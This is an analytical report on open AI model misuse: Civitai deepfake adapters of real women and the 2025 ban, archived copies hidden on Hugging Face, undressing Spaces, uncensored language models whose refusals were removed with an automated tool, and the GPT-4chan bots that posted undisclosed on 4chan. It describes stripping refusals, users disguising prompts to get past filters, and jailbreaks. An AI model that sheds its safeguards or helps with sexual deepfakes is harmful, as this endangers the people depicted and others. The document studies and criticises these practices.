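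Developers adopted these licences widely. McDuff and colleagues estimated in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) that about 40,000 software and model repositories used one by the end of 2023. They also found many different versions of the clauses and called for standard ones. The count is a poor measure of how many developers agreed with the terms, because anyone who altered Stable Diffusion and shared the result had to keep them.

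Enforcing the licence is much harder. The woman in a fake picture isn't a party to it, so she has to rely on the company that owns the model to act for her. The company would have to learn about the picture, identify an anonymous user and decide that a lawsuit is worth the money. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects a model's trained parameters. An adapter that reproduces an actress's likeness doesn't obviously break the licence until somebody uses it to harass her, so the licence leaves the same gap as Civitai's own rules did.

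Usage terms can constrain a business. Stability AI changed its policy to prohibit sexually explicit content from July 31, 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) told users that the site had to act at once to remain compliant, and Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its image generator the day before the policy took effect. This fits Widder's point that companies, at least, pay attention to licences. But copies on people's own computers kept working, and the new policy did not distinguish between an explicit fake of a real woman and an explicit drawing of an imaginary person.

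### How many models, and of whom

Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai for every model tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. They analyzed only the models' metadata and generated no images. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man, and two depicted groups. The tag was used loosely. More than 1,000 of the models depicted people known from Instagram, including one person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

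Wagner and Cetinic found a similar number, 33,804 adapters, using a different label, Civitai's own flag for a "person of interest." Both teams studied the same website over about the same period. Their agreement suggests that the labels are reliable, but it isn't independent evidence of what people did with the files.

A download count can't provide that evidence either, because one person may never open an adapter they download and another may make thousands of pictures with it. Creators tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2 percent "nude." Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some creators hid the intended use to stay within the rules. This is plausible, since 14 of the top 100 depicted performers in pornography. But people can also use an adapter of an actress to make a mock film poster.

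The people depicted are better evidence of how the models are used. None of the individuals in the top 100 was known mainly as a politician, which suggests that satire is not the main use. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled by hand 15,349 models built on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer family of open-weight image models. About 2,000 were meant to depict real people, and judging by the names, 96 percent of those people were women. Interest in fan art or film effects is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

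Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the subjects and kept only the answers the models agreed on. They identified 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both sexes, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The method can recognize only people with a public record, so an adapter of someone's former girlfriend would not appear in the results. The number of private people depicted by adapters on Civitai is therefore unknown. The public counts also exclude files that people exchanged in closed groups.

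Ghosh and colleagues studied demand instead, collecting 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. A language model picked out possible requests for deepfakes, and a single researcher checked every one, to spare others from graphic material. This confirmed 323 requests, or 6.7 percent of the bounties. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. The language model saw only the text of requests with explicit example pictures, so it could have missed some in which only the pictures identified the target.

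Just 24 of the 323 requests had example pictures that Civitai rated as adult. The other 299 counted as safe because they had no such pictures, regardless of their text. Nobody can tell from a request for a clothed portrait adapter how the requester later used the adapter.

Civitai put a notice on many of these requests, saying that only "work-safe" images were allowed and that the person depicted could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86 percent of the deepfake requests classed as safe but only 58 percent of the adult ones. In August 2024 Civitai banned all bounties for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued.

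Civitai enforced its rule about children far better. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. The company reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month. Civitai could evidently enforce a rule at that scale, at least for files whose purpose was easy to recognize.

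Some users objected to the deepfakes others requested or posted. Ghosh and colleagues describe one case in which commenters questioned the ethics of a deepfake request. The requester replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife, but gave her no way to confirm this. Another user complained, in a suggestion to the company titled *Facial Recognition*, that sexual images of real people were a frequent breach of the rules and that moderators might dismiss a report if they didn't recognize the person. He wanted Civitai to detect such images automatically.

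### What the adult share can show

Most adult material on Civitai is a separate matter from deepfakes. An explicit picture of an invented adult doesn't depict anyone without their consent, and it is legal in most Western countries. People may still dislike it or worry about whose photographs were used to train the model. But the objection to a sexual picture of a real woman who never agreed to it doesn't depend on what else the site hosts.

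Wagner and Cetinic examined the ratings of more than 40 million images that users posted on Civitai and found that the share rated as adult content rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. They see signs of a self-reinforcing process in which attention and rewards for one kind of content make it increasingly normal.

The rise is too large to dismiss, and Ghosh and colleagues saw a similar one in bounties, where adult requests passed half of the weekly total by September 2024. The cause is harder to identify. The users of January 2023 may have become more tolerant, or they may have left. People who want a picture for a school newsletter can use many other image generators, most of which refuse explicit requests. A site that permits those requests will gradually attract the people other sites turn away, so its share of adult content can rise even if no user's views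 change.

The figure also depends on what counts as adult. In at least part of their analysis, Wagner and Cetinic included anything above the mildest of Civitai's five ratings, and the second-mildest covers revealing clothes and light gore. Ghosh and colleagues set the threshold one rating higher. Wagner and Cetinic also warn that automatic filters wrongly label pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, and women outnumbered men by about six to one in the sample of images they checked.

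Counting posted images is also different from counting models. Only 3.7 percent of the Stable Diffusion models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled had names that indicated a sexual purpose. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that the chief executive, Justin Maier, had been arguing that the share rated "PG-13 or above" was under 20 percent when a user complained that 90 percent of the site was adult content. The two may well have been counting different things.

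Civitai permitted models of real people from the beginning, and the first model tagged "Celebrity" appeared in the month the site opened. Unlike NASA's engineers, the community seems not to have slipped from an earlier, stricter standard for releasing such models. Civitai's rules on them became stricter over the next two years, while the share of adult content was rising.

### How one image board's vocabulary spread

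Making an adapter requires captioned pictures, and most people use a program to write the captions because doing it by hand is slow. Several popular captioning programs take their vocabulary from Danbooru, an image board for anime fans whose members label pictures with short tags. Danbooru has many tags for sexual acts and body parts, and comparatively few for nature or art history. Other programmers then built these captioning programs into widely used tools for making adapters.

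Wagner and Cetinic looked for traces of this in the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai and could identify the captioning program for about 11,000. More than 70 percent of the adapters matched Danbooru's vocabulary, while 14 percent matched the main alternative, which writes ordinary sentences and has no explicitly sexual terms. Danbooru's tags also appeared in 43 percent of the models of real people, who have no connection with anime.

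Among the models whose files preserved readable captions, about half contained at least one sexual tag, 5.6 percent contained terms that usually refer to sexualized drawings of children, and 2.1 percent contained "rape." The makers may not have chosen or even read these words, since the tagging program may have applied them by mistake.

Danbooru's members were sorting drawings for one another. The programmers who built the captioning tools needed a large set of labelled pictures, and Danbooru had one. A hobbyist who later used one of these tools on photographs of a singer was probably just accepting the default setting. Nobody weighed the harm and decided to tolerate it, so this differs from both a slipping standard and an excuse. It should also be easier to fix than either, since the makers of a few captioning tools could remove the worst tags for everyone who installs a new version.

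The same vocabulary can also help prevent abuse. Haidra, which runs image models on volunteers' computers, uses a captioner trained on Danbooru to recognize and block abusive pictures.

### The ban of May 2025

Civitai had made smaller changes before. In late 2023, after an investigation by 404 Media, it stopped its own image generator from accepting prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. Users could still download the models and run them on their own computers with any prompt.

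Card payment companies applied the pressure that mattered most. In early May 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money on depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find. Civitai explained that "some things have to change in order to continue operating," according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its payment company dropped it anyway, and from May 23 users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

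On May 22 Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. The company called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" in its *Policy Update* (2025). It also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. The ban covered even innocent pictures, such as fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him.

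Civitai made clear that it would rather have kept the models. It wrote that it had "spoken at length about the value of likeness content" and that the decision "wasn't made lightly." It acknowledged that many creators would find the change frustrating and said it hoped to bring such models back once there was a way to verify consent. It mentioned legislators' concerns about non-consensual imagery but expressed no regret to the women depicted in it. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the company had come to think the models were wrong, but it was trying to persuade angry users that it had no choice and may have left out reasons that would have annoyed them further.

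Pressure from payment companies works because a website can't easily replace them, as booters had also found. But these companies don't answer to the users or to the people in the pictures, and they tend to treat lawful adult art and deepfakes as the same risk. Tensor.Art, a rival site, "temporarily" restricted both pornographic models and depictions of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. A better-targeted rule would have restricted only the depictions of celebrities.

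Civitai later turned Civitai Green from a filtered view of the site into a separate safe-for-work site with its own currency, which people can buy by card. In April 2026 it moved all mature content to civitai.red, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*.

### Five thousand files called "Test model"

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* welcomed the ban and expected it to remove all of the roughly 35,000 models in the study by Hawkins and colleagues. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under the ban, according to later data from Wagner and Cetinic. Members of a Telegram group for non-consensual pornography urged one another to download what they could, and one prolific member complained that the removal "really affect me."

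Other users had begun an archive on the chat service Discord as soon as they heard about the payment trouble. They copied models to Hugging Face, a much larger site where researchers and companies share AI models of every kind. For 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a reporter matched more than 5,000 of the copies against Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted files. Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 models of real people in their Hugging Face sample, although they had searched differently.

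The archivists gave the copies names such as "LORA," a common technical term for an adapter, or "Test model," so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for an actress's name. A separate website listed each model's real name with sample images and a link to the copy. The archivists evidently expected Hugging Face to remove the files if it recognized them. Some probably thought they were protecting a public resource from payment card companies. The collection included two models of Vladimir Putin that could be used for satire, but the great majority of the models were of famous women.

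The 5,000 copies were at most a tenth of what Civitai had deleted. More surely survived on private computers, and the reporter could find only copies that the archive had indexed. One archivist said that many thousands could not be saved. The more people could still find the models they wanted, the more this supports the argument that the models were already available.

It wasn't clear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues thought that models of real people probably did, citing a clause against content published without the consent of the people represented. The 404 Media reporter found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models that Transformer reported to it, according to the publication's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

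### Hugging Face in 2026

A year later, users no longer needed to download anything. Hugging Face offers "Spaces," small web pages where anyone can try a model in the browser. The European nonprofit AI Forensics tested them in June 2026, and *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three experiments.

Researchers used a language model to read the source code of nearly 500 of the most popular Hugging Face Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3 percent of the Spaces had code to check their output, and none checked what users asked for or uploaded. The researchers then gave the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked in six plain words for a topless version. Seven of the models produced one. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI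 that undresses people, report finds*.

For the third experiment, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, which a language model sorted. Seventy-three percent were sexual. Of those, 83 percent were requests to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, who was a woman in 95 percent of cases. Among all the sexual requests, 6.7 percent targeted a minor. Only 3.6 percent of all requests involved recognizable public figures, which suggests that the earlier studies of celebrity models missed the people now most at risk. Bouchaud and Semenzin caution that they couldn't tell how many of the ordinary-looking people were real.

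The researchers call the 73 percent a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use, but that seems too confident. People who get an error message may rephrase the request and try again, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't catch these repeats. The researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, which protected people's privacy but meant the study couldn't count users. Unmoderated tools may also attract people whom ChatGPT has already refused. The finding is strong evidence that such requests are common on open image-editing Spaces, but weaker evidence of their exact share.

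Hugging Face also hosted posts in which users compared undressing services by price, by "anatomical correctness" and by how well they preserved the victim's face. These consumer reviews suggest that the writers expected readers to treat the practice as normal.

AI Forensics gave Hugging Face its findings before publication and included some of the company's feedback. According to press reports that US Senator Maggie Hassan quoted in a letter to the company's chief executive (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried, and how a person who discovers that a Space was used to make a fake nude image of her can report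 it.

Hugging Face has a point that a single filter might not fit all 1.5 million Spaces it hosts, since their code comes from many different people. But it doesn't need to read every prompt to find the worst Spaces. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that tests from outside whether a Space will produce such images, and which had already identified some that do. Hugging Face could at least have tried this on its most popular image editors. Unlike the volunteers on the face-swapping project, it provides the service people use to make the pictures and can switch a Space off.

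### What the law covers

Legislators first targeted the images themselves. The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid complaint. An EU directive of May 2024 requires member states to punish people who make or alter sexually explicit material depicting someone and then make it public without that person's consent. Neither prohibits making such an image and keeping it private.

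The UK went further in 2025, when Parliament made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake or to ask someone else to create one. The Online Safety Act had covered only sharing them, which Hawkins and colleagues note drew criticism. A British user who posted an explicit bounty for a real woman would now risk prosecution for the request alone. Civitai has blocked UK visitors since July 2025, when new duties under the Act took effect.

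Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* notes that the EU and the UK have also moved against "nudify" apps. The European Parliament gave final approval on June 16, 2026, to a ban that would apply from December 2. The EU's Council still had to adopt the package when Bouchaud and Semenzin published their report in July. The ban covers AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images. The safeguard requirement could matter a great deal for image-editing Spaces, because AI Forensics found that hardly any of them had safeguards.

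An adapter that reproduces an actress's likeness is a harder case because it isn't itself an intimate image, its sample pictures may show nothing indecent, and it can't produce anything until somebody combines it with a model on a computer that no regulator inspects.

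## Language models released with their refusals removed

Companies that release open-weight language models usually train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a bomb or committing fraud. Anyone who downloads such a model can undo that training. People call the result an uncensored model, and hobbyists have published thousands of them on Hugging Face, where users also stored copies of Civitai's celebrity adapters.

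Removing a model's refusals mostly works. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied at least in part with 80.0 percent of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied, and its judgments matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7 percent of a sample of 300. A jailbreak has a similar effect, but the user has to know the trick, and the company may find a way to block it. An altered model will usually answer a plain request from anyone who has a copy.

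### The makers' case

In 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford published *Uncensored Models*, an essay about several altered models he had released. He wrote that most open-weight chat models were trained on ChatGPT's answers and had learned its refusals too. He thought the refusals reflected American law, American popular culture and a liberal bias, and he saw no reason everyone should accept OpenAI's values. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he wrote, naming Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims.

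He also thought that refusals got in the way of legitimate work. A novelist may need a character who tortures people, and many models would not help write one. Erotic role-play is legal even if people disapprove of it, and a person can wonder how a bomb works without intending to build one. In one of his examples, taken from a popular model's training data, someone posed a puzzle about a spy who hides the words "meet me tonight" in a list of quotes about success, and the recorded answer was a refusal to assist with espionage.

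Hartford is bluntest about ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote, comparing the model to his toaster, car, lighter and knife. This is close to Freedom 0, but Hartford applies the principle to a program's answers as well as to who may run it.

Others have since added arguments about security and power. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, said such models are useful for cybersecurity research and catching criminals. The developer of an automated tool for removing refusals complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He argued that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever."

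The makers have a point about needless refusals. A security tester whose model won't discuss an exploit has much the same complaint as the researchers who objected when GitHub deleted exploit code. Their worry about power is also reasonable, because a company that trains a model to refuse customers' requests can keep an unrestricted version for itself.

Hartford's disagreement with his critics seems sincere rather than an excuse. He wrote under his own name and conceded that refusals are "unarguably a good thing" in popular chatbots open to anyone on the web. But he published the essay after releasing the models, so it can't show that he held this principle before releasing them. He also dismissed people who oppose all such models as not "very interesting, nuanced, or complex," which is what Sykes and Matza called condemning the condemners.

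### Objections

The argument from ownership supports less than Hartford uses it for. It gives him a good reason to alter the model on his own computer, but publishing the model gives it to other people, including some who want to hurt somebody. Publication did help the many novelists who could not have altered a model themselves, but defending it on that ground depends on what strangers will do with the model, and Hartford's ownership of his computer is no longer relevant.

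Hartford's argument from pluralism works best for questions on which people disagree. Democrats and Republicans may want different answers about immigration, but few in either party want a chatbot to help a stranger build a bomb, and a model without refusals will do that too. Hartford answers that each group needs a model without built-in values before it can add its own. A commenter on the essay asked how he could recognize a biased answer, and whether he would just be adding his own bias "in some other direction."

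Hartford's concession about public chatbots also weakens his argument, since anyone can turn a published model into one. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 52 websites that offered uncensored models to the public, many for a fee. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,000 computers in 130 countries running open-weight models that outsiders can reach over the internet. Most of those models may well be ordinary, but no company monitors how people use them.

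The tool's developer told NPR that a language model is like a search engine, which criminals can also use. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, was more worried about encouragement, which a search engine doesn't give. He had seen altered models cheerfully encourage a would-be bomber, and feared the effect on "somebody that has no other kind of social connection."

It is harder to say how much practical help these models give. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test of how models respond to terrorists' requests. The test found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on the altered models, which is unsurprising because their makers had set out to remove them. The fact that a model answers a request doesn't show that the answer would work, or that a terrorist couldn't have found it elsewhere.

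The danger will grow as the models improve, but Hartford's argument from ownership doesn't depend on what a model can do. His 2023 models were weak by today's standards. By May 2026, open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to an international report that NPR cites. Someone who accepts "it's my computer" as a sufficient reason to publish a model that writes horror stories has no obvious reason to reject the same argument when a later model can plan a break-in.

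Hartford asked GPT-4 to write a reply to his essay, and the reply brought up the risk of misuse. He published it in *GPT-4's Rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, where he allowed that both sides had some validity but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct."

### Counting the models

The AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its paper, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), reports 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies, which are typically smaller files that run on a home computer. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. The number of copies per original averaged 2.4 but varied widely. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models, or about nine per model.

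10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the other 75 percent as ambiguous, which in effect means dual-use. General chatbots were the most common type, at 37 percent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 percent each.

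These figures are uncertain because a language model sorted the files in a single pass, and 10a Labs never checked its decisions against human judgement or measured how often it was wrong. The count is of uploads, so the same model can appear many times. It also leaves out private collections and other hosting sites, and probably misses many applications in languages other than English.

Another problem is that the census classes every application as either malicious or ambiguous, with no category for harmless ones. A program that summarizes contracts and happens to recommend an uncensored model counts as ambiguous. The census also has no category for models to which a group has added its own values, so it can't show how often anyone has carried out Hartford's plan.

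In Lin and colleagues' study, two security professionals reviewed 229 such applications on GitHub and judged most of them benign and only 14, or 6 percent, malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, not hacking. The sample was smaller and older than the one behind the newer figure of a quarter, and criminals may have taken up the models since. But no human checked the newer figure, so it would be rash to repeat it as a measurement.

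### Easier to make, easier to install

Removing a model's refusals took some expertise until late 2025, when a developer released a tool that automated the job. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

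The tool is very likely responsible for much of this increase. Sokhansanj had noticed growth slowing in the summer of 2025, so the jump wasn't just a continuation of an existing trend. But 10a Labs attributes only a little over half of the new models to the tool, which leaves roughly 150 a month made by other means, well above the earlier 89. Some makers may have used the tool without saying so, since many uploads don't mention a technique, or interest in uncensored models may have been growing anyway.

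Developers were publishing about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began to speed up in mid-2025, before the tool existed. 10a Labs links this to a free service that lets a developer install a ready-made model with one command. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention that service, while 14 percent mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of models, which the service offers by default.

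The timing rules out the tool as the cause of the early growth, but it doesn't prove that the installation service caused it. Applications built on ordinary language models may have multiplied just as fast over the same months, and 10a Labs doesn't compare the two. Still, developers seem to have cared more about convenience than about choice. They made heavy use of a few models that were easy to install and little use of most of the thousands available.

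### Three jobs and no one answerable

Several people often work on an uncensored model before anyone uses it. One person alters it, another converts it into smaller files, and a third builds an application around one of those files. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 people or groups who altered models and at least 1,011 who converted them. Only 24 percent of those who altered models also converted them, and 61 percent had published just one altered model.

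The busiest repackagers work more like a conversion service than campaigners. The largest account takes requests from the public, has about 3,000 discussions on its request page and has automated part of the work. Uncensored models make up 80 percent of its output. They make up only 6 percent of the more than 26,000 conversions by another of the top three accounts, so its owner may hardly notice them. The remaining account chose models by looking for words associated with uncensoring, so its owner almost certainly knew what they were.

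This arrangement gives everyone involved a plausible reason to think that someone else is responsible for the harm. The person who altered the model can say the user is responsible, as Hartford did when he told readers, "You are responsible for whatever you do with the output of these models." The repackager can say that he only changed the format of a public file, and that somebody had asked him to. The application's developer can say that he used a model anyone could install. Sykes and Matza would call these denials of responsibility, but each is partly true. A fraudster who uses the application may depend on all three people without having dealt with any of them.

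10a Labs counted files but did not interview the uploaders, so its count can't show whether they feel accountable. People who work on open models routinely divide work this way, so the arrangement doesn't look like a scheme to avoid blame. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes a hobbyist who published a new chat model but couldn't afford to train larger versions. Other members of the forum r/LocalLLaMA donated computing power, trained the larger versions and shared smaller files with everybody. The community praises repackagers for their work on other models, and they do the same work on uncensored ones.

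Businesses also offer uncensored models, though an identifiable company is at least easier to hold responsible than an anonymous hobbyist. One company commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known maker and sells access to it. Hobbyists then produced 73 repackaged versions, according to 10a Labs, and 77 projects on GitHub use either the model or the company's service, including at least one copy of a chatbot that criminals had sold. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) reports on a Palo Alto startup that advertises AI that "doesn't say no." Its latest product is an altered version of an open-weight model that a Chinese laboratory had released the month before.

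Hugging Face could make a large difference by acting on a few accounts, because the five most popular accounts in Sokhansanj's study served 60.6 percent of the downloads he could track. Yet only 16.5 percent of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified carried the site's warning that they were not for all audiences. Deleting an original model has little effect once others have copied it, and Lin and colleagues also found a third of the models they identified on other hosting sites. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that he was preparing to keep it available if the big sites turned against such models.

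One of the three largest repackaging accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that the copies persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many it found. If most are no longer available anywhere, removing a large account is more effective than its report suggests.

### Criminal use

Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Most advertised applications for purposes such as writing malicious code, hacking and erotic role-play. In the others, experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative to the chatbots that criminals sell. A forum user in NPR's report wanted AI to make scam calls, and another member recommended the automated tool. NPR also reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have asked an uncensored model how much explosive it would take to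 destroy Trump Tower.

This is good evidence that criminals and extremists are interested in the models, but it doesn't show how many crimes the models have made possible. Someone who posts an advertisement or a boast may never carry out an attack. Scam victims can't tell which model wrote the script, and using the models leaves no record with the companies that first trained them.

The 52 websites show more clearly what people pay for. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered more than one service. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users and charged from $19.99 a month. It had begun to remove prompts that described child sexual abuse, but users were disguising new ones to get past its rules. Nearly half of the sites used models whose licences forbade commercial use, which suggests that a licence forbidding harmful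 use would have done little to deter the sites' owners.

Lin and colleagues define abuse broadly, treating all sexual role-play as malicious, including role-play between consenting adults, and describing it as cybercrime. Their total of 11,598 uncensored models also includes some base models that nobody had trained to refuse. The most popular of these base models accounts for nearly 20 million downloads, many of them presumably by people who wanted an ordinary language model. The headline figures therefore combine the prompts about children, which are a real crime problem, with a great deal of legal behaviour.

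### What the forum condemns

The best evidence of this community's standards comes from Lee and colleagues, who analyzed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. Many members disliked the "paternalistic" filters of commercial chatbots, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut." On misuse, they argued that bad actors would always exist, whether or not anyone released models. Some predicted that a ban would push people towards a black market, where they would be more likely to download something dangerous to themselves.

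Members held one another to standards, but none of the examples Lee and colleagues give shows a member condemning a release because of what a user might do with it to somebody else. Members criticized people who picked flattering test results, broke compatibility with older files or showed off an application without sharing its code. They warned about model files that could attack the computer of anyone who opened them. One told a developer that his program should not collect data about its users without their consent. Some also condemned AI companies, in one case for "looting the commons" by training on other people's work.

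Members disagreed more than this suggests. Lee and colleagues write that members thought the risk of misuse was low, but they counted 14 comments that rated the risks of AI as high and 14 that rated them as low. The comment they quote to illustrate high concern is about companies that sell lonely people an artificial partner and harvest their data. This is again a worry about harm to users, though the other 13 comments may have raised different concerns.

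The study is limited evidence about uncensored models. Most people on the forum have probably never altered a model. Lee and colleagues chose popular discussions about openness and practical development, so they could have missed an argument about a harmful release. One researcher coded all the discussions, and they ended before the automated tool appeared.

In *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, a thread on the Hugging Face page of one of Hartford's models, some users ridicule ethical objections to the model. One threatens, apparently as a joke, to call the "internet police" unless he takes it down. Others reply that the model scratched their car and stole their apples, or thank God that it is unethical. Another writes that people should be free to choose their own values. The only practical complaint comes from a user whose test questions the model refused to answer. The thread is a poor guide to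 what the whole community thinks, because people who disapprove of such models have little reason to visit the page.

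## Academic machine learning: GPT-4chan, impact statements and surveillance research

Academic researchers can object to one another's work in ways that hobbyists on a model-sharing site can't. Reviewers can reject a paper, a university's ethics board can stop an experiment, and a conference can change its submission requirements. In June 2022, hundreds of AI researchers objected more bluntly by signing a letter that condemned a man for letting bots post on a hateful message board. The field has seldom objected in that way to research that helps cameras find and follow people, although such research is routine and affects far more people than the bots did.

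### GPT-4chan

4chan is a website where people post anonymously. Many users of its "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/, write racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages, and some academics study the board for that reason. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues published a dataset of 134.5 million posts in 3.3 million /pol/ threads, covering June 2016 to November 2019. They hoped it would help researchers studying social media and language processing.

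Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher whose YouTube videos explain new papers, used the dataset to train GPT-J, an existing open-weight model, to write like the board's users. He called the result GPT-4chan and had bots post its output on /pol/ without telling anyone they were bots. By Kilcher's count, which the researcher Andrey Kurenkov reports in The Gradient (2022), the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. Kilcher also said that they wrote more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. Users grew suspicious because the same poster seemed to be everywhere. According to Fortune (2022), the bots also left many posts blank because the model had learned from users who posted pictures without text.

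On June 3, 2022, Kilcher released a video about the project in which he called GPT-4chan "the most horrible model on the internet." He uploaded the trained model to Hugging Face, along with a page where visitors could try it, and published code for running it on a server, but not the bots' code. He warned in the documentation that the model would probably produce hate speech and strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits.

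Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, alerted Hugging Face the same day. The company hurried out a feature that let it restrict who could download the model, and soon afterwards disabled all access. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, when the feature wasn't ready. A Hugging Face employee later wrote that the company should probably have asked him to wait.

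### Kilcher's defence

Kilcher described the project as a prank. He said that bots and foul language were "completely expected on /pol/" and that its users had suffered nothing worse than confusion. He challenged his critics to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused, or was likely to cause, and that someone couldn't cause with a simple script, an older model or GPT-J. He argued that the model was not much use to a spammer without his bot code, since most websites require an account and even 4chan had blocked him. He granted that publishing more information always has some effect, but doubted that it was significant.

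Much of this is true. GPT-J and the dataset were already public, so a competent programmer could have repeated the training, and nobody documented harm to a particular person. But Kurenkov points out that Kilcher had saved a spammer the work of training a model, which many people who can write a bot don't know how to do. He also compares demanding evidence of harm to publishing a malware kit and declaring it safe a few days later.

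Kilcher also said that researchers could use the model, for example to improve hate speech detection. That was a reason to give it to researchers, and he could have offered it to those who contacted him, as he did with his records of the bots' conversations.

Kilcher also claimed that GPT-4chan was more truthful than the much better-known GPT-3 because it scored slightly higher on a test of common misconceptions. The score does not support this. Kurenkov notes that both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test, so a model that had merely lost some of what it had learned in training would have scored higher. Kilcher argued that he had meant to show the test was flawed, but Kurenkov could not find anywhere Kilcher had presented the result that way.

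Kurenkov also read the project's channel on Kilcher's public chat server. The members had expected ethics researchers to be angry, and at one point they planned a paper on whether the bots could pass for people. In about three months of work, they wrote a lot about the code and test scores but nothing about possible harm, though they may have discussed it in voice calls, which leave no record. Kilcher's warning in the documentation shows that he knew what the model would produce, but his arguments that this was harmless seem to date from after the criticism began.

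### The letter

On June 21 Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Rob Reich, a professor there, circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. By July 5 it had 360 signatures, including those of Kurenkov and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, the signatories called the deployment "a clear example of irresponsible practice." They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, but objected to posting its output among people who didn't know it came from a machine.

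In a comment preserved by the AI Incident Database, Oakden-Rayner wrote that there was "nothing wrong" with making and testing a model like GPT-4chan, and that her main concern was that anyone could use it. She also argued that no ethics board would have approved Kilcher's experiment, because it exposed people, some of them probably minors, to thousands of discriminatory comments without their consent.

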